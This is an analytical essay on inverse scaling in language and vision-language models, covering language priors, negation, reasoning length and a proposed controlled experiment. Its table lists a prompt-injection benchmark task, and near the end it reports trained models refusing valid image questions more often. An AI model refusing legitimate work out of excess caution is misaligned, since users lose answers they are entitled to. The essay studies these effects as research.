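*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. The table combines these results with GPT-4 results from McKenzie and colleagues and from OpenAI.

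| Task | What the model must do | Likely cause | PaLM, 1B to 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | strong prior | U-shaped | – |
| Memo Trap | give a famous quotation a new ending | strong prior | U-shaped | worse than guessing |
| Redefine | use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | strong prior | inverse | – |
| Prompt Injection | ignore commands inside the text it copies | strong prior | inverse | – |
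| Modus Tollens | accept a valid inference | unwanted imitation | U-shaped | nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern | distractor task | inverse | mixed |
| NeQA | answer questions that contain "not" | distractor task | U-shaped | – |
| Sig Figs | round to significant figures, not decimal places | distractor task | U-shaped | – |
| Into the Unknown | pick the fact that adds something new | distractor task | inverse | good |
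| Hindsight Neglect | judge a bet by its odds | misleading examples | U-shaped | perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | solve an equation after repetitive examples | misleading examples | rising | nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U shape. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which makes them reliably wrong. Large models can do the real task. Accuracy should therefore start near chance, fall below it and then recover as models grow.

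Adding one solved example to the prompt made three of the four remaining downward trends U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with model size on four tasks and was almost perfect at every size on Modus Tollens.

A task with a U-shaped trend can still be hard for the largest model. Even with one example, the 540B model did worse than the 1B model, or not much better, on six of the ten tasks whose trends were U-shaped or flat. McKenzie and colleagues also note that without an example, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA.

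Inverse scaling has been especially persistent on Memo Trap. GPT-4 scored lower on it than every GPT-3 model, although it did well on most of the other tasks with available results. Even with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell slightly at PaLM's largest size. McKenzie and colleagues expect larger models to overcome distractor tasks and misleading examples, but they find it harder to predict how scale will affect strong priors. A larger model might learn when to give the prompt more weight, or it might reproduce its training text even more faithfully.

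### Famous quotations and usual colours

Strong priors most closely match Padlewski and colleagues' guess about images. Training makes "fonder" very probable after "Absence makes the heart grow", just as it makes "yellow" very probable for a banana, and in both cases the prompt contains evidence for a different answer. Vo and colleagues make the same comparison when introducing their altered pictures, noting that knowledge memorised from the internet usually helps language models but can bias their answers.

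The comparison is limited because the evidence in Memo Trap is a plain written instruction. A language model receives those words intact, so poor perception can't explain why it writes "fonder". With a picture, larger models may also perceive more, which would counteract a stronger prior. We should therefore expect less regular trends for pictures than for quotations, which matches the results. Nearly every model family got steadily worse with size on Memo Trap, whereas on counterfactual images larger models follow the picture less in some families and more in others.

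In the prize results, inverse scaling on Resisting Correction was stronger in two series of models that developers had trained further on human preferences, although this training is supposed to make models better at following instructions. Later training can evidently change how strongly a prior affects the answer, which might be one reason why families differ. A similar difference in training might explain why size has opposite effects in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but no experiment has tested this.

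### Do larger models fall for optical illusions?

If larger models imitate human mistakes in text, they might also imitate human mistakes when they interpret pictures. Optical illusions are a natural test, since people see differences in them that aren't there. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, made 100 pictures in which two identical objects, such as grey circles on backgrounds of different brightness, look different to people. They tested 12 models from four families and concluded that larger models are more susceptible to illusions.

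In one of their tests, a model had to say whether two objects had the same colour or size, first in a plain picture and then in an illusion. "Same" followed by "different" counted as humanlike, and "same" both times as free of the illusion. About half of all responses fitted neither pattern, mostly because the model couldn't tell that the objects in the plain picture were identical. The published counts let us work out the humanlike share of the rest:

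| Humanlike share (%), smallest to largest model | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-IO | 13 | 35 | 53 | 81 |
| OFA | 9 | 35 | 44 | 31 |
| InstructBLIP | 29 | 47 | | |
| LLaVA | 6 | 3 | | |

Only Unified-IO shows a strong, steady trend. The pictures were also variations on just 16 originals, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests.

Even a clear trend wouldn't prove that the models were imitating human text. The paper cites earlier work in which image classifiers trained on labeled pictures were also misled by some illusions. And a humanlike answer isn't always a mistake. If someone asks for "the darker square" in a picture where two identical squares look different, the most helpful response is to point to the one that looks darker.

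A newer experiment separates the two meanings of the question. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) compares two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and the presumably larger Sonnet, with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that fits the illusion.

| Illusion answers (%) | Haiku | Haiku, reasoning | Sonnet | Sonnet, reasoning |
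|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the physical fact | 13 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Question about appearance, with the true answer stated | 71 | 81 | 89 | 87 |

Sonnet reported the physical fact more accurately and also gave more humanlike answers about appearance. A test whose questions don't specify fact or appearance could therefore score the better model as more easily fooled. This makes the 2023 finding weak evidence of inverse scaling, although a comparison of two commercial models can't establish the effect of size either.

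Sonnet may not have measured anything in the pictures. A model that recognises a famous illusion can recall that the two lines are equal without comparing them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests for this with variants of 27 classic illusions in which the misleading elements are changed or missing. A model that answers from memory should repeat the memorised answer even when it doesn't fit the picture, much as it calls a blue banana yellow. When a model does this, unwanted imitation and strong priors are hard to tell apart, because a memorised fact about an illusion is itself a prior.

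### Overlooking the word "not"

Negation was a distractor task in the prize, and Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested it on images in *NegVQA*. They used GPT-4o to negate ordinary questions about pictures, which produced 7,379 two-choice questions such as "Who did not write this book?" Qwen2-VL 72B, which they name as the best of the 20 models they tested, got 92.2 per cent of the original questions right but only 72.7 per cent of the negated ones, although their table gives Molmo 72B a slightly higher score of 74.5. People got 89 per cent of a sample of 100 right, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

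A simple formula shows how negation could cause a U shape. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original questions and *r* the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the "not". If it overlooks the "not", it is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) = ½ + 2(*r* − ½)(*a* − ½)

When *r* is below one half, a model that gets better at the original questions gets worse at the negated ones. With *r* at 0.3, for example, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on the negated questions from 46 to 34 per cent. If *r* then rises to 0.8, accuracy on them rises to 74 per cent. Zhang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the U-shaped trend they report.

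Their results fit it less well than the abstract suggests. Four of the seven families, Qwen2-VL, Molmo, DeepSeek-VL and InstructBLIP, improve from their smallest model to their largest without a clear dip. VILA improves, dips and improves again, and LLaVA-1.5 gets worse from 7B to 13B. Cambrian is the only family with a simple U, and it has just three sizes. The formula also gives an estimate of *r* for each model:

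| Model | Original questions (%) | Negated questions (%) | Estimated *r* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian 8B | 83.8 | 55.7 | 58 |
| Cambrian 13B | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
| Cambrian 34B | 87.4 | 59.9 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 85.4 | 53.4 | 55 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.8 | 57.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |

In Cambrian and LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the original questions hardly changes between the two smaller sizes, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy on the negated ones. The 13B models also seem to overlook "not" more often than the smaller versions, which the explanation doesn't predict. These estimates are rough because they assume that every error comes from overlooking the negation or from being unable to answer the original question. For InstructBLIP 7B, which scored only 28.9 per cent on negated questions,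 the formula gives an impossible negative value, so that model must have gone wrong in some other way.

The LLaVA-1.5 result is still useful, because Kamath and colleagues found that the same two models' scores differed in the same direction on another negation test. The scarcity of negation in training data may contribute. But size alone is a poor predictor of how a model handles negation. Two versions of Molmo, both with 7 billion parameters, scored 38.6 and 55.3 per cent, a larger gap than most model families show between sizes.

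Models fail on negation mainly because they misread the question, but distractor tasks can also come from the picture. The reversals on BLINK's camera questions look like a good example. If Qwen3-VL 32B reports how the picture shifts instead of how the camera moves, its error resembles the one in Sig Figs, where larger text models rounded correctly but to decimal places instead of significant figures. Liao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a tendency to reverse front and behind emerged in larger models. In each case, the large model can do something the small one can't, but it isn't quite what the question asks.

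Of the four causes, distractor tasks are the most plausible explanation for the visual reversals in which a large model scores far below chance, since strong priors fit these cases poorly. If Wei and colleagues are right about text, a more capable model should eventually learn the real task, and its accuracy should recover.

Misleading examples have no obvious counterpart in these results, because most visual benchmarks don't include solved examples with their questions. But a model can still learn a misleading pattern in training. For instance, ducks usually appear on water in photographs, so a model may identify a bird by its background.

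### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers also use "inverse scaling" for a different effect, in which the same model does worse when it reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect on very easy text questions. One prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning.

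In some tests, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning. In others, they let a model answer each question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. When the prompt contained five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest attempts to 30 per cent on its longest. It showed no such drop when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. A model may write more on attempts that are already going wrong, so comparing shorter and longer attempts doesn't prove that length causes errors. The drop in Opus 4's accuracy is better evidence because it occurred with both methods.

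One of their tests resembles a counterfactual image. It imitates the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is only how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the test included more irrelevant text, apparently because this made the puzzle harder to recognise. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise got slightly fewer prior answers when they blurred everything in a picture except the parts to be counted.

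Inverse scaling with model size and inverse scaling with reasoning length seem to have mostly different causes, though. Gema and colleagues tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, and found that accuracy hardly fell as the models reasoned for longer.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, looked for the same effect in images. They took photographs of a single subject, such as a dog or a fish, and used an image generator to add as many as four other objects. Four reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then had to choose which of nine categories best described the main object. All four models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer.

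Extra objects lowered accuracy, but even four of them changed the average length of the reasoning by less than 10 per cent. Irrelevant statements in text, by contrast, had led to longer reasoning. The extra objects did change the content of the reasoning. Qwen3-VL 8B was right more than 97 per cent of the time when fewer than a fifth of the details in its reasoning concerned the added objects, and almost always wrong when more than half did. Objects that suggested another category lowered accuracy the most.

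Some of these errors are debatable. In one example, the model correctly classified a ray as a fish. After the researchers added a tyre, it mistook the ray for a sea slug and chose "vehicle" because the tyre was more prominent. But "vehicle" isn't an absurd label for a picture dominated by a tyre.

The link between longer reasoning and errors may also come from poor visual information. When Bae and colleagues reduced the number of image tokens, Qwen3-VL 8B reasoned for longer and made more mistakes. Missing visual detail may make a model write more, because it is less certain, and also make it more likely to answer wrongly.

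They also tested the models on pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird in a meadow. Reasoning models did much worse on these pictures than versions that answered directly, and wrote about four times as much. All four reasoning models did better when told to reason from the bird's own features. The models were all about the same size, so these results don't show whether larger ones are more easily misled.

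### Writing instead of looking

Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested 22 models on 12 kinds of task in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) and found that step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at counting objects and locating them in a picture. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of reasoning consistently lowered performance across 13 tests of spatial questions. Models specially trained to reason often did worse than the models they were built from. Without the picture, models that reasoned step by step still described visual details, which they must have made up from what pictures usually show.

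One explanation is that the model pays less attention to the relevant part of the picture. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) finds that prompts such as "think step by step" spread attention more widely over the image. Another explanation is that the model comes to rely on its own text. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests this with questions about depth and position. The researchers kept a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and swapped the picture for a matching twin. The swap made a difference of only 2.0 to 8.9 points in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the picture had little further influence on the answer once these models had described the scene.

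Language can also override vision without a strong prior. A model that writes "the chair is behind the table" may treat its own sentence as evidence, even if it misread the picture. The most capable commercial models in the same study largely avoided this problem, so greater size or more reasoning doesn't inevitably cause it.

The kind of reasoning matters too. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) found that models counted better when they wrote down each object's coordinates as they went. Coordinates make it easier to keep track of a crowd than phrases such as "the third person from the left". *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to refer to regions of the picture in its reasoning, and the best versions beat the ordinary 27B model on two spatial tests. A small model can therefore beat one nearly seven times its size because it was trained differently,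 even if the larger model's size does no harm.

### Could large models simply write too much?

Large models may also do worse because their answers are too long. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 text models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. On 115 of these (7.7 per cent), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. The large models' answers to these 115 problems were 59 per cent longer.

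To test whether response length was the cause, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, limiting responses to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent and the small models' fell by about 3 points, reducing the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8.

The title promises a reversal, but that happened on only two of the five benchmarks:

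| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, no limit (points) | Small models' lead, short answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The two reversals are based on 24 problems. On GSM8K, the large models' new lead of 7.7 points amounts to one problem in 13. Hakim selected all 115 problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have helped those models somewhat. Testing a new prompt of the same length, without the word limit, would have shown how much of the improvement came from changing the prompt at all. Hakim acknowledges that the four large models were especially prone to long answers, which makes the overall effect an upper estimate.

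Even so, a gain of 26 points is large, and wordiness could matter for pictures in at least two ways. Long answers may draw a model's attention away from the image, as *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) suggests for tasks such as telling similar species apart. They also contain more claims that can be wrong. If each detail in a description has a 5 per cent chance of being false, a description with ten details has a

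1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

chance of containing at least one error, while a one-word answer has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

This may have affected Vibe-Eval, where a grader judged whole answers. But in the toy-shop example, Claude 3 Opus picked out the wrong hat, so even a shorter answer, such as "Red," might have been wrong.

Wordiness can't explain most of the other visual cases. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the scores of two possible next words, so the models couldn't give long answers. Saxena and colleagues told every model to answer directly. When they let both models in each reversal reason step by step, the smaller model's typical lead disappeared. The large models caught up here when they wrote more, whereas on Hakim's text problems they did so when they wrote less.

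## What experiment would test the language-prior explanation?

The best test would be to train models that differ only in the size of the language model, the size of the vision encoder and the amount of image training. Researchers could then check whether the larger models' extra errors match the answers those models give without the picture. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and Saxena and colleagues leave a controlled study to future work. Other researchers have tried parts of it, and their results support some steps of the explanation much better than others.

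### Three claims in one guess

Padlewski and colleagues' guess from 2024 combines three claims, and each one could be wrong without the others:

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language models have stronger priors | Without the picture, larger models give the usual answer more often and more confidently | Blind answers are no more predictable in larger models |
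| The vision side is weak relative to the language model | A larger encoder or more image training helps most when the language model is large | The benefit is absent, or no bigger for large language models |
| This weakness lets the prior cause the larger models' failures | Their extra errors match their own blind answers, vanish when picture and prior agree, and shrink when only vision training increases | The extra errors don't match the blind answers, or are just as common where there is no usual answer |

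Qwen3-VL 32B may well have strong priors and a relatively weak encoder. But that wouldn't explain its errors about camera movement, because "left" is no more common than "right".

On a question with four options, an error will match a wrong blind answer (one given without the image) by chance about one time in three. To support the language-prior explanation, the larger model's errors on questions that only the smaller model gets right must match the larger model's blind answers clearly more often than that. This match rate should also be higher than the smaller model's rate on questions that only the larger model gets right.

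### What models answer without the picture

Leading models do surprisingly well on visual benchmarks without any images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four commercial models on six benchmarks and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

which averaged 70 to 80 per cent. On MMMU-Pro, for instance, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without the images, or 48 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with them.

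The mirage score exaggerates what models have learned, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70 per cent with the scans and 50 per cent by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71 per cent.

High blind accuracy also doesn't have to come from general knowledge. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and the average radiologist. It must have learned patterns in how people wrote the questions, which are unrelated to priors such as bananas being yellow.

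An experiment should use identical wording with and without the picture, because GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it contained only the question. The question should also name the object, since Ding and colleagues found that models asked about "this animal" without the picture rarely give its usual number of legs. Ideally, the experiment would test a plain grey picture as well as no picture, as *HumanVQA* (2026) does.

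Even a careful comparison of the two answers can't show that a model ignored the image, because the image and the language prior may lead to the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a match only as a proxy for ignoring the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This would be a bad idea in a test of inverse scaling. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove

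1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

or 58 per cent of the questions by luck alone. The questions that remain are also disproportionately ones whose obvious answer is wrong. After this cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, when guessing among the five options would give 20. A model with a strong prior will look bad on such a selection even if it uses pictures as well as any other model. It is better to keep all the questions and record the blind answer to each.

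### Larger models drop their blind answers more often

*Seeing is Believing* uses blind answers, given without the picture, to compare models of different sizes. Its 4,500 pictures show rare but possible scenes, and each has a four-option question whose correct answer is unusual. The researchers asked each question without the picture, then with it, and measured how often a model kept a wrong blind answer. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each open family. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

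| Family | Correct blind answers | Kept a wrong blind answer (%) | Image share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 2B to 38B | 182 → 102 | 52 → 30 | 45 → 68 |
| InternVL3, 2B to 78B | 223 → 81 | 63 → 37 | 33 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 72B | 236 → 119 | 63 → 37 | 31 → 60 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 201 → 147 | 59 → 43 | 36 → 55 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B to 27B | 164 → 111 | 56 → 39 | 38 → 58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5B to 72B | 381 → 208 | 72 → 60 | 23 → 35 |

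The correct answers are unusual by design, so a model that gets fewer of them right without the picture has more conventional expectations. The number of correct answers without the picture falls at every step up in size, which supports the claim that larger language models have stronger priors. But once they see the picture, larger models are also more likely to change the answers they gave without it. The share they keep falls at 14 of the 15 steps and rises by 0.15 points at the other. The paper's abstract says that reliance on priors "does not improve with scale". That may be true of some categories of question, but it seems inconsistent with these totals.

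On Vo and colleagues' pictures, the 72B Qwen2.5-VL model followed the picture less than the 7B model did. In this test, however, the 72B model keeps its blind answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the 7B model. The earlier result is therefore probably due more to Vo and colleagues' unusually hard questions than to a general bias in the larger model.

The trend with size will look too steep if small models are more prone to always choosing option A, because a model that does this also keeps its "blind answer". Reordering the options between the two conditions would solve this. The paper also reports that the share of questions on which the picture hardly changed the model's confidence did not shrink with size, and grew in some families. Larger models may therefore have a minority of priors that the picture does little to shift, which the averages don't show.

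### Changing the prior but not the picture

If a language prior causes an error, weakening the prior should correct the error without any change to the picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives ten examples in which rewording a question weakens the prior and corrects the answer. In one of them, the new wording lowered the probability of "nose" as the expected word from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to the correct "face". These are chosen examples, so they show that rewording can correct an error but not how often it does.

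*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) changed models' priors by putting a sentence before the question. When the sentence stated the expected answer, three models followed the picture less, but the drop was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the change in the prior predicted. The sentence probably also acted as evidence in its own right. A sentence meant to weaken the prior had no such side effect in two of the three models, so it is a better tool for an experiment.

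Training can weaken priors too. *Seeing is Believing* trained Qwen3-VL 8B on sentences about real exceptions to its strongest priors. Afterwards, the model kept its wrong blind answers 35 per cent of the time, down from 43, and its accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent. Sentences can't improve a vision encoder, so the model must already have had the visual information for many of the questions it got wrong before.

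*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports the only one of these tests that compares model sizes. Putting 16 solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy on counterfactual images by 27.2 points for a 235B model and 15.1 points for a 32B model, with little effect on ordinary images. The gains at 4B and 8B were smaller and less specific to counterfactual images. This pattern fits the idea that priors cause a larger share of errors in larger models. The gains also suggest that weak vision wasn't the main obstacle, because the encoder didn't change.

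### One recipe, many models

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the controlled training the full experiment needs. They argue that published models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause, so they trained every part of their models from scratch on the same data, with language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on ordinary visual questions but didn't test language priors.

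They found that visual scores fell when the first 25 to 75 per cent of training used only text, even though the total number of image-text examples stayed the same. Liew and colleagues had found no such effect on visual benchmarks. Until someone explains the difference, every model in the experiment should start training on images at the same point.

A reasonable grid would combine four language models, from about 1 to 32 billion parameters, with three encoder sizes and three amounts of image training. That makes 36 combinations, or 108 training runs with three random seeds each. The language models should go well above 6.4 billion parameters, because many of the puzzling reversals involve models of 8 billion parameters or more.

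Few laboratories could train so many models from scratch, but more could start from open language models of several sizes trained on the same text, as Roger and colleagues did for Robin. Brown and colleagues use a learning-rate schedule that lets one long run replace separate runs of several lengths. The rate stays constant after a short warm-up, so researchers can copy the model at any point and finish the copy by lowering the rate over the last 10 per cent of its training. But a longer run includes more text as well as more images, so some control runs would need extra text in place of the extra images.

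Each model would answer the same questions about three kinds of picture:

- an ordinary picture, such as a yellow banana, to check that the model can answer the question at all
- a matched counterfactual image, such as a blue banana
- a picture with no usual answer, such as a vase, to measure perception without a prior

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses ordinary pictures as this kind of check. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B fell by about 50 points when the pictures were altered, so most of their errors on the altered pictures didn't come from a general inability to answer. The models should answer each question perhaps ten times, with the options in a different order each time, to separate errors that recur from those that occur because two answers are nearly tied.

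Robin's 20 models are public, so a pilot study could use them without new training, though they are small and weak by current standards.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the counterfactual images. The further measurements should then differ between the explanations:

| Measurement | Language prior overrides usable visual information | Visual detail is lost before the language model can use it | Chance |
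|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answers to open-ended questions | Prior answers replace correct ones | Prior answers replace other errors | No consistent pattern |
| Pictures with no usual answer | Larger model does at least as well | Both models miss the same details | No consistent difference |
| More image training | Larger model's deficit shrinks | Errors fall at every size | Deficit changes unpredictably |
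| Weaker prior, same picture | Correct answers rise, most in the larger model | Prior answers turn into other errors | No consistent change |
| New training seeds | Deficit returns | Same details stay missing | Deficit disappears |

The questions in the first row need to be open-ended. If they were multiple-choice, the smaller model's lucky guesses could produce inverse scaling even if both models lost the same visual detail.

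More than one of the explanations could be true, and the result may well differ between questions about colours and questions about legs. The three-part guess would fail for a type of question if the larger model still did worse with new seeds, and neither a weaker prior nor more image training narrowed the gap. That would point to some other cause, such as the model answering an easier question than the one in the prompt.

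### How many questions would it take?

Most existing tests are too small to detect a modest difference between two models. For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96√*p* + 0.84√(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²

where *p* is the share of questions that are flips and *d* is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If a quarter of the questions are flips and the models differ by 5 points, then

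*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4975)² / 0.0025 ≈ 780

The number falls quickly for larger differences:

| Difference in accuracy (points) | Questions needed if 25% are flips |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 780 |
| 10 | 190 |
| 20 | 50 |

Most BLINK subtasks have 120 to 170 questions, which is enough to detect a gap of 11 to 13 points but not one of 5. Real pairs of models can also disagree more often. Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B disagreed on 36 per cent of the Jigsaw questions, and at that rate detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,130 questions. Testing 50 kinds of question at once would require a stricter significance threshold for each, and a threshold of 0.001 would raise the 780 questions to about 1,700 per kind.

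Testing the main prediction takes an even larger sample because it compares two gaps. The larger model's lead should be smaller on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones. If flips were equally common on both kinds of image and independent of each other, detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps would take about 1,560 matched pairs, while Alzahrani and colleagues had 554.

More questions don't remove the luck of training, which is why the experiment needs several seeds. Suppose that retraining a model typically shifts its accuracy on one kind of question by 3 points. The gap between two models trained once each would then typically be off by

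3 × √2 ≈ 4.2

points, however many questions they answered. With five seeds per size, the typical error would fall to 1.9 points.

### Training models to use the picture

Some training methods reward a model for relying on the image, so they can partly test the language-prior explanation. If larger models fail because they give the image too little weight, the reward should help them more than it helps small models.

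*Evidence-RL* (2026) introduces a reward called Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement. During training, the model proposes an answer to a question about a picture. The software then blanks out a region containing a relevant object, by replacing its image tokens with an average of their neighbours, and measures

*s* = log *p*(answer | full picture) − log *p*(answer | picture without the region)

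If *s* is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to give the same answer without seeing the object. The software also calculates *s* for other regions of similar size. A correct answer gets a higher reward if it depends more on the object than on those regions.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea, counterfactual policy optimization, in *CFPO*. The method finds the image tokens that the question attends to unusually strongly, replaces their content with the average over all image tokens, and rewards the model if its predictions change. In one example, a model with ordinary training says that a rainbow flag typically has seven colours, so six would remain without yellow. The model trained with the new reward lists the six colours in the picture and correctly answers that five would remain.

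Both papers include the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The last row is an average over the six benchmarks on which Yu and colleagues report both methods at both sizes.

| Gain in accuracy (points) | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence-RL*, nine benchmarks, compared with the original model | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| *Evidence-RL*, FREAK only (pictures that contradict expectations) | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| *CFPO*, six benchmarks, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 1.6 |

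The larger model gains slightly more on the nine-benchmark average, but not in the other two rows, which include FREAK, the most relevant benchmark. This is weak evidence either way, because 3 to 7 billion parameters is a narrow range and Yu and colleagues took the results of ordinary 7B training from another paper.

*Evidence-RL* reports a much bigger average gain, 11.3 points, for Qwen3.5 9B. This is the only model for which it includes a control that rewarded correct answers alone, and the control lost 1.2 points. The original model's scores look doubtful, though, because the table gives Qwen3.5 9B exactly the same starting score on VLMs Are Blind as the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 46.44 per cent, which may be a copying error.

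The method seems to change how the model uses its knowledge without erasing it. On eight text-only benchmarks, the trained Qwen3.5 9B lost only 0.27 points on average. When asked about the mass of a cement truck and shown a blank image, the original model chose the sensible answer, while the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image.

Neither method shows which part of the model was at fault, because a reward for using the picture could improve perception, arbitration or both. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) narrows down the cause by training only small add-ons to the language model. Across ten models, the share of answers that treated a blank or unrelated image as evidence fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. The models also refused more often when the image was valid, so part of the improvement is general caution.

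### Why commercial models can't settle it

The most capable models are the obvious ones to test for a strong prior, but Saxena and colleagues left them out because their developers don't publish parameter counts. If a developer's premium model follows the picture less than its cheaper one, the cause could be a difference in size, training data, image resolution or encoder. Outside researchers can't retrain either model with a new seed or more images, and often can't see the models' output probabilities.

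Commercial models can also become unavailable in the middle of a study. *HumanVQA* tested a Gemini 2.5 model with images, but that model was no longer accessible for the test without images. The blind answers came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead.
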